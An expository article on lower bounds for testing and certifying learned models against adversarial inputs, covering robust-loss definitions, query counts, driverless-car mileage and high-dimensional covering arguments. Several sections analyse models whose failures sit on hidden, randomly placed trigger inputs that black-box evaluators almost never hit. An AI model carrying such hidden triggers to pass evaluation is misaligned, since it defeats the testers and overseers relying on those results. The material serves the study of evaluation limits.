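# Lower bounds on the cost of verifying and defending learned models against adversarial inputs

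## What is counted when a model is checked by queries?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns a label. Machine learning builds classifiers by fitting them to examples, and they tend to do well on new inputs that resemble those examples. They can fail on inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, and researchers call an altered input that causes such an error an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, cites stop signs that vision systems misread as speed limit signs. It adds that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

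Firmer assurance about a model requires resources such as queries, data and computing time. A lower bound is a theorem about the least amount needed. It may apply to an outside tester with a finished model, an attacker looking for one bad input, or a developer who can still change the model. A bound for the tester does not automatically apply to the developer.

### A line in the plane

Suppose each input has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, and is drawn uniformly from the square where both lie between −5 and 5. The true label is 1 to the right of the vertical line x₁ = 0 and 0 to the left. Training has produced a classifier h that puts the line at x₁ = 2 instead, so h returns 0 between the two lines, where the true label is 1. That strip is 2 units wide out of 10, so the ordinary error of h is 20 percent.

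An adversary can now move any input by a distance of up to 1. The perturbation set of x, written U(x), is the set of inputs the adversary may substitute for x. Here it is a disc of radius 1 around x, but *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) allows any rule that assigns to each input a set containing that input. The robust loss of h is the probability that, for a random input x with correct label y, some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y.

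An input counts towards the robust loss if it lies in the error region or the margin region. In the error region, h mislabels the input even when it is unchanged. In the margin region, U(x) contains a point that h labels differently from x, which in the picture means that x is within distance 1 of h's line. The error region is the strip from 0 to 2 and the margin region is the strip from 1 to 3. The robust loss is the probability of their union, the strip from 0 to 3, which is 30 percent. Adding the two regions' probabilities would give 40 percent, because it would count the points between 1 and 2 twice.

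The overlap can determine which classifier has the lower robust loss. Ashtiani and colleagues built two distributions over seven points, and two classifiers whose error regions and margin regions each have probability exactly 1/3 under both distributions. A learner who knows all these probabilities still cannot tell which classifier has the lower robust loss, because one is better by 1/6 under the first distribution and the other is better by 1/6 under the second.

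### Constant in the ball, or correct in the ball

The definition above compares h(z) with the true label of the original x, but other definitions use a different label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the existing definitions by the label that h(z) must match, and the picture gives a different number for each.

| h(z) must equal, for every z in U(x) | Usual name | Failure rate, line at 2 | Failure rate, line at 0 (the truth itself) |
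|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own label at x | prediction change | 20% | 20% |
| the true label at x | constant in the ball | 30% | 20% |
| the true label at z | exact in the ball | 40% | 0% |

A perfect classifier has a constant-in-the-ball loss of 20 percent because the true label changes inside some of the discs. This rarely happens with invisible pixel changes to photographs, and Diochnos and colleagues note that all the definitions coincide when small changes to an input never change its true label and the model is right on the original inputs. Neither condition holds in general. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), by Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, recommends the constant version when the classes are well separated and the exact version when much of the data is close to the boundary.

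In practice, the two versions differ in which correct labels the tester needs. The constant version requires only queries to the model and the correct label of each sampled input. For the exact version, the tester needs correct labels at points that were not sampled, and so needs a source other than the model to provide them.

The theorems for the two losses also differ. Suppose each input is 10,000 random bits, 1 percent of inputs have the correct label 1, and a classifier always returns 0. Its constant-in-the-ball loss is 1 percent however many bits the adversary may flip. But a bound by Diochnos and colleagues shows that, for any classifier on n random bits, about 1.17√n flips raise an exact loss of 1 percent to 50 percent, which is about 117 flips here.

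The same split appears in learning. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, consider two candidate truths, "copy bit 1" and "copy bit 2", and data in which those two bits always agree. No sample of any size can separate the candidates, but flipping either bit makes them disagree. Any learner therefore has an expected exact loss of at least 1/2 when the truth is chosen at random between them. They extend the argument to show that, when the data distribution may be anything, a polynomial number of random examples is not enough to learn any non-trivial class against an adversary who flips one bit. The same data pose no such obstacle under the constant version, but only because both candidates already have a loss of 1, so a learner judged against the best rule in the class cannot do worse than that rule.

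The constant version is the most widely used, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), and "robust loss" without a qualifier means that version.

### Four jobs with very different prices

A query is one request for the model's output on an input that the tester chooses. Estimating ordinary error takes relatively few queries. The tester draws m random inputs with their correct labels, queries the model once on each, and reports the fraction it got wrong. The trials are independent and each answer is either right or wrong, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the reported fraction differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). For 95 percent confidence, an estimate within five percentage points takes 738 queries and an estimate within one point takes 18,445. The count grows as 1/ε² and does not depend on the dimension of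 the input, so it is the same for two features as for a million pixels.

The square in 1/ε² is unavoidable in general, because it is needed even to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε. After m tosses, the expected numbers of heads differ by mε, but chance typically shifts each count by about √m/2, so the coins can be reliably told apart only once m is at least on the order of 1/ε².

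Certifying a model means bounding its robust loss, or ruling out failures near one input, with a stated guarantee. The tester still samples inputs, but must now determine whether the model fails anywhere in each input's perturbation set. One query is enough to tell whether an input x is in the error region, but telling whether it is in the margin region may take far more. Suppose inputs are strings of 100 bits and the adversary can flip up to three. The perturbation set then has 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 members, and if the model could be any function, the tester has to query every member before declaring x safe. Doing this for 738 sampled inputs takes about 123 million queries. Knowing that the model belongs to a restricted class can cut the number of queries per input to a handful, although Ashtiani and colleagues also found simple classes for which no finite number is enough.

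An attacker can stop after finding one failing input, because that input refutes the statement "x is safe" and anyone who knows the right label can check it with a single query. If the model may be arbitrary, 166,750 passes do not settle whether x is safe, because a safe model and one that fails only on the string left out would both produce them. A certifier who has found no failure therefore still has to account for every untested input.

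Random passes limit how often failures can occur, but they don't show that no failures exist. Ruling out a failure rate of ε takes about 1/ε passes. In the plane, an adversary can push a point at x₁ = 2.95 across h's line by moving it 0.95 to the left, but only about 1 in 150 random moves within the disc crosses that line. Over the whole square, a random move changes the model's label about 4 percent of the time, while the margin region holds 20 percent of the inputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) designs efficient audits of quantities like that 4 percent, and states that such an audit certifies average-case robustness under a chosen distribution of perturbations but not robustness against every permitted one.

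A defender, who is not given a fixed function to search, can retrain the model on correctly labeled adversarial examples, evaluate its predictions under added noise, or use formal verification methods. NIST counts these among the most promising directions, but notes that retraining and added noise reduce accuracy and that verification requires more computation.

### Queries, samples, computation

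Query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some algorithm can do a task to a stated reliability. Sample complexity counts inputs drawn from the relevant population, usually with correct labels, for training or testing. Computational complexity counts the steps an algorithm takes. A task can require far more of one of these than of another.

Couteau and colleagues study an auditor who checks a model owner's claim about an average, such as an error rate. The gap g is the difference between the deviation the auditor must accept and the deviation the auditor must reject. If the owner does most of the evaluating and the auditor spot-checks, the auditor needs only about 1/g evaluations of the model. The auditor still needs about 1/g² fresh samples from the real population, and they prove that no exchange with the owner can reduce that for averages away from 0 and 1. At g = 0.01,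 leaving constants aside, the auditor needs 100 evaluations and 10,000 samples. Which requirement is the larger burden depends on whether human graders or field data cost more.

Gourdeau and colleagues point out that deciding whether the label changes anywhere inside the perturbation set could be computationally intractable, even when both the set and the model are fully known.

A query count also means little unless we specify what information one query provides. Gourdeau and colleagues (2022) show that a learner who can request true labels near its training examples still needs a total number of samples and queries exponential in the adversary's budget, even for simple AND-rules on uniformly random bits. They then consider a stronger query, which checks whether the learner's hypothesis is correct everywhere in a given ball and returns a counterexample if it isn't. When the ball is as large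 as the adversary's, robust learning becomes possible for several such classes of rules under any data distribution. Answering such a query still requires searching the ball for errors, and the query count doesn't include that work.

### Who may look at what

A tester with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal computations. NIST uses "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data, and "gray-box" for the range between black-box and white-box. In the plane, someone who can read h finds the number 2, subtracts it from x₁, and knows the exact distance to the boundary without a single query. Finding that distance is harder in a large neural network, even with access to the weights.

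The number of queries also depends on how the tester picks inputs. Srivastava's (2026) preprint, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines a passive evaluator as one who draws inputs at random from a test distribution, and an adaptive evaluator as one who chooses each query based on earlier answers. Given two points with different labels, a tester who repeatedly halves the segment between them locates the point where it crosses h's line to within a millionth of the segment's length in 20 queries. A tester who must list evenly spaced points in advance needs about a million. Halving works because the boundary is a line and each answer rules out half of what remains. When the failure is at one isolated point, a pass rules out only the point tested, so adaptivity gives almost no advantage.

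### What a lower bound quantifies over

A query lower bound of q for a class of models means that, for every algorithm that makes fewer than q queries, some model in the class causes it to fail more often than the stated reliability allows. This covers adaptive and randomised algorithms, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The hard model must be allowed to depend on the algorithm, because for any fixed model a trivial algorithm can print the correct verdict without making a query. A worst-case bound therefore applies to a class of models and cannot show that a particular deployed model is hard to check.

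The usual proof constructs two models that should get different verdicts but give the same answers to every query the tester is likely to make. If the tester is adaptive or randomised, the prover hides the failure at random. Srivastava does this with a set of triggers, inputs that switch on a hidden failure, arranged so that each new query hits the set with probability ε. After m queries the chance of any hit is at most mε, whatever the strategy. So for every adaptive tester there is a model on which its estimate of deployment risk has an expected error of at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), where L ≤ 1 is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and ordinary ones. This bound is very general but small, under a quarter of a percentage point when ε is 1 percent. When triggers are rare in testing but common in deployment, Srivastava's argument against adaptive testers relies on the assumption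 that certain cryptographic functions are hard to invert.

An information-theoretic lower bound holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power, because the outputs it sees carry too little information. A computational lower bound applies only to testers with limited running time, and it rests on an unproved assumption, such as the security of a cryptographic scheme. Gourdeau and colleagues proved a computational lower bound for robust learning from the comparatively mild assumption that some classes are hard to learn in the ordinary sense.

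The class of functions a theorem covers matters as much as the number of queries in its bound. A bound over all functions on 100 bits is easy to prove, and it applies to a tester who knows nothing about the model. It is much less relevant to a developer, who chooses the model and may be able to choose it from a class that can be checked with few queries.

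## How many tests does it take to find a rare failure or rule one out?

Suppose a model fails with probability ε on a random input from the test distribution. One test misses the failure with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. A tester who wants that probability to be at most η needs

m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − ε)),

which for small ε is very close to ln(1/η)/ε. Take ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05. Then ln 20 is 2.9957 and −ln(0.999) is 0.0010005, so the quotient is 2,994.2 and the tester needs 2,995 tests. After 2,994 tests the chance of having missed the failure is still 5.001 percent, and one more test brings it down to 4.996 percent.

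Theorem 6.1 in Srivastava's preprint gives 2,996 for the same case. The theorem states that detection requires ln(1/η)/ε tests, but its proof shows only that this many are enough. The exact formula shows that the required number is never below (1 − ε)·ln(1/η)/ε, so the number of tests needed under random sampling is known almost exactly.

The number of tests needed depends much more on how rare the failure is than on the confidence required. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence raises the count from 2,995 to 4,603, while a failure ten times rarer raises it to 29,956 at 95 percent confidence. The first failure takes 1/ε tests on average, or 1,000 here, but that average is a poor guide to when to stop, because a tester who stops at 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of having seen no failures.

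### What a clean record supports

A tester who has run m tests without a failure can solve the same equation for ε to find the highest plausible failure rate. Setting (1 − ε)^m equal to 0.05 gives ε ≈ 2.996/m, which statisticians round to 3/m and call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The rule slightly overestimates this limit when m is small. For ten tests, it gives 30 percent, while the exact value is 25.9 percent.

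The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the model would pass every test less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that this particular model is below the limit also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a model fails once in 1,000 inputs and a 10 percent chance that it never fails. After 2,995 passes and no failures, the probability that it fails once in 1,000 inputs is still 31 percent by Bayes' rule.

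Ruling out a failure rate takes fewer tests than estimating one. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the error rate to within one percentage point takes 18,445 tests, but 299 tests are enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent if the model passes all of them. With one failure in m tests, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/m to about 4.7/m, and with two it rises to about 6.3/m.

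The calculation also depends on the tests being independent. Suppose a tester writes 599 prompts and runs five near-copies of each, and the model handles all five alike. Those 2,995 tests provide only as much evidence as 599 independent ones, so the chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand failure is 55 percent, instead of the 5 percent it would be with 2,995 independent tests.

### Driving until something goes wrong

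In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to driverless cars, treating each mile as one test. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, then n miles without a death demonstrate that reliability with confidence C = 1 − R^n. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

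For reported injuries, which happen about 70 times as often as deaths, the same fleet would need two months. Both figures assume that the event being counted never occurs during the test. To measure a death rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, a tester must wait for about 96 deaths, because a count of random events typically fluctuates by its square root and (1.96/0.2)² is 96. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

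Alphabet's Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the 275 million required, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Clubic adds that this is still too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The miles also include at least one death. *Data*, a 2026 Arizona newspaper report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts every road death, regardless of fault. If the record contains exactly one death, the distance required rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

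The evidence on more frequent harms is much stronger. Over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than the roughly 50 in its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo chose the benchmark and did the analysis, so the comparison depends on its adjustments for location. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied 50 million Waymo miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Clubic. A few hundred million miles can therefore show whether the cars cause fewer serious injuries, but the death rate remains uncertain.

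### Le Cam's two-point method

Someone deciding whether to release a model may care more about the average harm it will do in use than about finding one failure. Srivastava's Theorem 4.1 gives a lower bound on the error of any passive tester's estimate of that average. The proof uses Le Cam's method, which reduces estimation to telling two models apart.

The two models behave identically except on a set of trigger inputs, where one of them is unsafe. A random input is a trigger with probability ε in testing and δ in deployment. L is again the gap in average loss between trigger inputs and ordinary ones, so the unsafe model's average loss in deployment exceeds the safe model's by D = δL. The tester may know both models in full detail but doesn't know which one is producing the answers.

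We can read the tester's estimate as a guess of "safe" if it falls below the midpoint between the two true risks and "unsafe" if it falls above. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least D/2.

How often must the guess be wrong? Let a fair coin choose the model, and let A be the set of test records that lead the tester to guess "unsafe". Write P₀(A) for the probability of such a record under the safe model and P₁(A) for its probability under the unsafe one. The chance of a wrong guess is

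½·P₀(A) + ½·(1 − P₁(A)) = ½ − ½·(P₁(A) − P₀(A)).

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when a single observation always tells them apart. Since P₁(A) − P₀(A) cannot exceed TV, the chance of a wrong guess is at least (1 − TV)/2. Multiplying this chance by the error of D/2 gives an average error of at least (D/4)(1 − TV), and the tester's error on the worse of the two models is at least that large.

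It remains to find TV for m random tests. Imagine giving both models the same m inputs. Their records can differ only if at least one of the inputs is a trigger, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m, so no event can differ in probability by more than that. Substituting this for TV, and δL for D, gives Srivastava's bound for a passive tester:

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The quantity (1 − ε)^m is the chance of missing the failure, which we also used to get 2,995. The constant 1/4 is conservative and can be replaced with 1/2, because the distances from any reported number to the two true risks add up to at least D. A tester who runs no tests and reports the midpoint of the two risks is off by exactly D/2 under either model, so the sharper bound is nearly exact when tests are few.

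A language model that samples its wording at random might misbehave on only one trigger prompt in ten and answer the others normally. If c is the total variation distance between the safe and unsafe models' output distributions on a trigger, each test separates the models by at most cε instead of ε. With c = 0.1, the tester needs about ten times as many tests for the same chance of telling them apart.

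### Yao's principle and the hidden trigger

A tester who can choose inputs can tell Le Cam's two models apart with one query, because the tester knows the unsafe model's triggers and can try one. To prove a lower bound for such testers, we therefore have to draw the trigger set at random, so that they don't know which inputs to try.

Yao's minimax principle states that, for any probability distribution over models, every randomised tester has a worst-case error at least as large as the average error of the best deterministic tester on that distribution. This holds because a tester's error on its worst model is at least its average error over the distribution. A randomised tester is equivalent to a deterministic tester chosen at random before testing starts, so its average error is an average over deterministic testers and cannot be lower than that of the best one. Someone proving a lower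 bound can therefore ignore the tester's randomness and study a fixed procedure facing a random model.

Suppose a model accepts 1,000 possible inputs and fails on exactly one, placed uniformly at random. A deterministic tester can base each query on earlier answers, but every answer is a pass until it finds the failure, so its queries up to that point follow a fixed list. If the list has m different inputs, it contains the failure with probability m/1,000, so finding the failure with 95 percent probability takes 950 queries. By Yao's principle, any randomised tester that makes fewer than 950 queries will miss the failure more than 5 percent of the time for at least one position of the failure.

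Random draws would take 2,995 tests here, so choosing the inputs takes fewer tests. The saving comes from never testing the same input twice, so a tester who follows a list fixed in advance gets all of it, and adapting to earlier results doesn't reduce the number further.

The argument extends to a trigger set of any shape, as long as each input belongs to it with probability ε. Until the first hit, the answers are exactly those of the safe model, so the list of queries is again fixed. Each query on the list is a trigger with probability ε, so the chance that a list of m queries contains at least one trigger is at most mε. Finding a trigger with probability 1 − η therefore takes at least (1 − η)/ε queries. At ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05 that is again 950, so no strategy can cut the 2,995 random tests by much more than a factor of three. The halving that located the line in the plane doesn't help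 here, because a pass gives no information about where to look next.

Srivastava builds such a set with a hash function, which assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The triggers are the inputs with numbers below ε. The hash function comes from a family in which the numbers for any m different inputs are independent, so each of the first m different queries has probability exactly ε of being a trigger, whatever the earlier answers were. A polynomial with m random coefficients can serve as the hash function, so a model would not need to store a long list of triggers.

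The chance of missing every trigger gives a lower bound on the error of a risk estimate. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the tester gets the safe model or an unsafe one with a random trigger set. If deployment traffic is spread over very many inputs, triggers make up a fraction close to ε of that traffic for almost every such set, so the two models' risks differ by about εL. After m passes, the tester must report the same number whichever model it is, and that number's distances from the two risks add up to at least about εL. The safe model always produces m passes, and the unsafe one does with probability at least 1 − mε, so the average error is at least about (εL/2)(1 − mε). Srivastava's Theorem 5.1 states a bound half as large, (εL/4)(1 − mε).

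The theorem's published proof wrongly treats the safe and unsafe models as equally likely after m passes, when the passes make the safe model slightly more likely. The argument above avoids that step, and the smaller constant allows for the approximation. The single-author preprint's extension to partly visible triggers has a more serious problem. The adaptive bound there includes a factor of 1 − c, which is zero for fully visible triggers, where the bound should reproduce Theorem 5.1.

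### Why the passive bound is so much larger

Suppose triggers make up 0.1 percent of test inputs and half of deployment inputs, and the loss gap L is 1. The two theorems then give the following lower bounds on the error, in percentage points of average loss.

| Number of tests or queries | Passive tester, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m | Adaptive tester, (εL/4)(1 − mε) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.3 | 0.0225 |
| 500 | 7.6 | 0.0125 |
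| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 2,995 | 0.6 | no bound |

The 500-fold difference between the columns comes almost entirely from the different situations they describe, not from the tester's ability to choose queries. The passive theorem assumes that triggers are rare in testing and common in deployment, and this mismatch enters the bound through the factor δ. If triggers were equally rare in both, δ would equal ε, and the passive bound at 100 tests would fall from 11.3 points to 0.0226 points, almost the same as the adaptive bound.

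The adaptive theorem cannot include the mismatch, because its triggers are chosen at random, independently of the deployment distribution. As Srivastava acknowledges, a set chosen this way contains on average a fraction ε of the inputs from any distribution. For δ to be much larger than ε, whoever supplies the deployment inputs must know something about the triggers that the tester doesn't. In Srivastava's separate cryptographic theorem, that information is a secret key.

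So the adaptive bound on estimation is not very alarming, because someone who ran no tests and reported a risk halfway between the two candidates would be wrong by only about εL/2, or 0.05 percentage points in the example. The limit of mε on the chance of finding a trigger is more useful when a single failure could do great harm, since a small average loss is then not very reassuring.

The passive bound, on the other hand, describes a common problem in testing. One of Srivastava's examples is a car tested on data with hardly any snow and sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. If the tests contain no snow, ε is 0 and the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests there are. Waymo notes that the cities in its safety data have no significant snowfall, so neither its crash record nor the human benchmark covers such weather. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University,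 raises a related objection in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety figures can understate the importance of unusual cases on real roads. More miles in the same cities would shrink the statistical error in those figures but would provide little information about snow.

Changing what the tester samples helps far more than adding tests. If half of all deployment inputs are triggers, five random deployment inputs will include at least one trigger with probability 97 percent, while reaching 95 percent under the old distribution takes 2,995 tests. The change requires access to deployment inputs, or a good guess about what they will look like. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about cars. They recommended supplementing ordinary driving with simulation, accelerated testing and tests of chosen scenarios, which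 produce dangerous situations more often than ordinary traffic does.

The adaptive theorem assumes triggers placed at random, but a failure that comes from training may well affect many similar inputs. In that case, a tester can use one failure, or even a near miss, to decide where to look next, and search tools trained on earlier failures can exploit the pattern. The lower bound of about 1/ε tests still applies to anyone who samples at random from the test distribution. For a tester who chooses inputs, it applies only to the extent that the model's answers before the first failure don't reveal where the failures are.

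## Why can the number of queries grow exponentially with input dimension?

When a model's answers don't reveal where its failures are, finding one takes about as many queries as 1 divided by the failure rate. In many dimensions, that rate can be tiny even if the failures fill a fairly wide region. Shrinking a ball to a tenth of its radius leaves 1 percent of its volume in two dimensions but only one part in 10 billion in ten, because the volume is divided by 10 for each dimension. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, one for each value that describes it.

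### A small ball inside a large one

Let the perturbation set be a ball of radius R around an input x, in d dimensions. Suppose the model labels every point in this ball correctly except those in a smaller ball of radius r that lies entirely inside it. The centre of this failure ball can be any point within R − r of x. A query finds the failure only if it lands within r of that centre, so a query that returns the right label rules out only the centres within r of it.

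To rule out every possible centre, the tester has to cover a ball of radius R − r with balls of radius r, one around each query. Volume is proportional to the d-th power of the radius, so this takes at least

m ≥ ((R − r)/r)^d

queries. With fewer, some possible centre remains uncovered, and a model that fails around it would give the same answers as a safe one. For r = R/10 the bound is 9^d. That is 81 queries in the plane, 3,486,784,401 in ten dimensions and about 10^95 in a hundred.

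This covering argument slightly underestimates the number of queries needed, because it ignores the overlaps between the small balls. A packing argument gives an upper bound. Suppose the tester chooses queries within R − r of x one at a time, each more than r from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every possible centre is then within r of some query, because otherwise the tester could have added it. Balls of radius r/2 around these queries don't overlap, and they all lie within R − r/2 of x, so there are at most (2R/r − 1)^d queries. In ten dimensions with r = R/10, that is 19^10, or about 6.1 trillion. The smallest number of queries that guarantees finding the failure is therefore between about 3.5 billion and 6.1 trillion.

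Accepting a 5 percent chance of missing the failure hardly helps. If the centre is placed uniformly at random, each query finds the failure with probability at most 1/9^10, so by Yao's principle even a randomised tester needs at least 3.3 billion queries. Uniformly random queries take about 30 billion, so choosing queries more carefully can reduce the number by at most a factor of about nine.

The bound becomes trivial when the failure ball is large. At r = R/2 the formula gives a lower bound of one query, and querying x is enough because every ball of that radius inside the perturbation set contains x.

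### A score that changes slowly

Many models compute a numerical score before they return a label, and a tester who sees the score might notice it falling near a failure. Suppose each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the score is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. The distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one number. The tester wants to rule out a score as low as −ε, where ε now measures how far the score falls below zero rather than a failure rate.

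Nesterov (2012), in *Lecture 1*, proves a lower bound for this problem with a device called a resisting oracle. This is an imaginary opponent who gives the least informative answer that some permitted function allows, and who settles on a function only after the tester has stopped. Divide the space of inputs into p^d equal cells, each 1/p wide, and let the opponent answer 0 to every query. If the tester makes fewer than p^d queries, at least one cell contains none. The opponent can then choose the function that is 0 everywhere, or a function that is 0 outside the empty cell and slopes down at rate L to −L/(2p) at its centre. Both fit every answer the tester has seen. Setting L/(2p) equal to ε gives p = L/(2ε), so the tester needs at least

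(L/2ε)^d

queries, when L/2ε is a whole number. With L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the dip extends only 0.005 in each direction, so 100 cells fit along each axis. In ten dimensions that makes 100^10 = 10^20 cells. A tester who made a billion queries a second would need about 3,200 years, and halving ε would multiply the count by 1,024.

A simple grid search matches the lower bound. The tester queries the centre of every cell. Every input is within 1/(2p) of a centre, so its score is at most L/(2p) = ε below that centre's score. If all 10^20 centres score at least 0, no input scores below −0.01. Nesterov concludes that the uniform grid is optimal in the worst case. The grid matches the bound this closely because its cells have the same shape as the balls of the chosen distance. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the corners of a cell are further from its centre, so the grid needs about 10^25 points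 while the lower bound stays at 10^20. For a fixed dimension d, both numbers still grow as 1/ε^d.

Putting the dip in a random cell extends the bound to randomised testers, as it did for the hidden ball.

The argument uses only the zero function and one dip function per cell, and very small neural networks can compute suitable dips. A ReLU unit, a common building block of such networks, outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two units compute the absolute value |xᵢ − cᵢ|, so 21 units in ten dimensions are enough to compute

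−max(0, 0.01 − 2·(|x₁ − c₁| + … + |x₁₀ − c₁₀|)).

This function is 0 except in a tiny region around the point c, and one such region fits in each cell. Someone who can only query the network may therefore need 10^20 queries to check it, even if it has just 21 units, although someone who can read the weights can find c immediately. Anyone who sets the weights by hand can make an isolated dip like this, but that doesn't imply that ordinary training produces them.

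### A flat boundary that just touches the ball

A failure region can also be very large yet hard to find with nearby queries. Suppose a model is either right everywhere, or wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary that touches the ball of radius 1 around x at a single point u. The tester may query any input within 1 + γ of x and must tell the two cases apart. This is a form of tolerant certification, since the tester may give either answer when failures occur only between radii 1 and 1 + γ.

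Put x at the origin. A query can fail only if it extends at least 1 unit along u. A query of length 1 + γ at an angle θ to u extends (1 + γ)·cos θ along u, so it can fail only if cos θ ≥ 1/(1 + γ). A pass therefore rules out at most the touching points within an angle φ = arccos(1/(1 + γ)) of the query's direction. For γ = 0.1, φ is 24.6 degrees. These points form a spherical cap, like the part of the Earth north of some line of latitude, and the tester must cover the whole sphere with such caps.

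To find out how many caps that takes, start with a solid cap, the part of a ball of radius 1 that lies at least c = cos φ from the centre in the direction of u. Take a point in it at distance t along that direction and distance w from the axis, so that t ≥ c and t² + w² ≤ 1. Its squared distance from the middle of the cap's flat face is

(t − c)² + w² ≤ 1 + c² − 2tc ≤ 1 − c² = sin²φ.

The solid cap therefore fits inside half of a ball of radius sin φ, so its share of the full ball's volume is at most ½·sin^d φ.

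The tester has to cover a surface, so one more step is necessary. If we pick a uniformly random point on a sphere in d dimensions and keep only d − 2 of its coordinates, the result is uniformly distributed in a ball of d − 2 dimensions. (In three dimensions this is Archimedes' result that equally thick slices of a sphere have equal surface area.) A cap's share of the surface is therefore at most ½·sin^(d−2) φ. Since sin²φ = 1 − 1/(1 + γ)², the number of queries satisfies

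m ≥ 2·α^((d−2)/2), with α = (1 + γ)²/((1 + γ)² − 1).

For γ = 0.1, α is 5.76, and in 100 dimensions α^49 is about 2 × 10^37. It falls to about 3 × 10^12 at γ = 0.5 and about 1.3 million at γ = 1. More room to query therefore greatly reduces this number, but it still grows exponentially with dimension for any fixed γ. At γ = 0, no finite number of queries is enough, because only a query at u itself would reveal the failure.

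*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) proves the same bound, apart from the factor of 2, for a different problem. An attacker wants to get a spam email past a filter with an alteration at most 1 + γ times as large as the smallest that would work. The attacker may query any input and knows only that the set of blocked inputs is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its members.

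In the proof, the filter blocks every query inside a certain ball and passes every query outside it. The blocked set could be the whole ball or only the smallest convex set containing the blocked queries. If the queries leave a cap of angle φ uncovered, the smaller set lacks that cap, and the smallest successful alteration is more than a factor of 1 + γ smaller than it would be for the whole ball. The attacker can rule this out only by covering the sphere with caps of angle φ.

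Queries from further away don't help Nelson and colleagues' attacker, because they pass under either set. But 200 such queries, placed along the axes at ten times the radius, are enough to defeat the flat-boundary construction in 100 dimensions. Restricting queries can still be realistic, because an attacker may have to submit legitimate objects such as emails rather than arbitrary points in the feature space, as Nelson and colleagues point out.

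The number of queries also depends on the shape of the perturbation set. If the size of an alteration is the sum of the changes to all coordinates, the perturbation set in 100 dimensions has only 200 corners. A convex blocked set that contains all the corners also contains everything between them, so 200 queries are enough to certify that the whole perturbation set is blocked. If the size is instead the largest change to any one coordinate, the perturbation set is a cube with about 10^30 corners. Nelson and colleagues' lower bound for the cube, which they obtained by counting how many corners each query can account for, is still 7 × 10^16 queries at 10 percent accuracy.

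### Why random noise misses a thin cap

The solid-cap calculation also bounds the chance that random noise pushes an input across a flat boundary. Suppose the noise is uniform in a ball around the input whose radius is k times the distance to the boundary. In n dimensions, the chance of crossing is at most ½·(1 − 1/k²)^(n/2) (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Theorem 1). For a picture with 3,072 values, that chance is below 10^−192 at k = 2 and below one in ten million even at k = 10.

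The chance is so small because of how volume is distributed in high dimensions. Nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. The outermost tenth of the radius accounts for 19 percent of the volume in two dimensions, 65 percent in ten and 99.997 percent in a hundred. Nearly all of the volume is also close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as the pole. A random perturbation in n dimensions is therefore almost as long as the radius allows, but only about 1/√n of its length points in any particular direction. For 3,072 values that is about 1/55, so noise needs a radius of roughly 55 times the distance to the boundary before it crosses regularly, while an adversary who knows the right direction needs only that distance.

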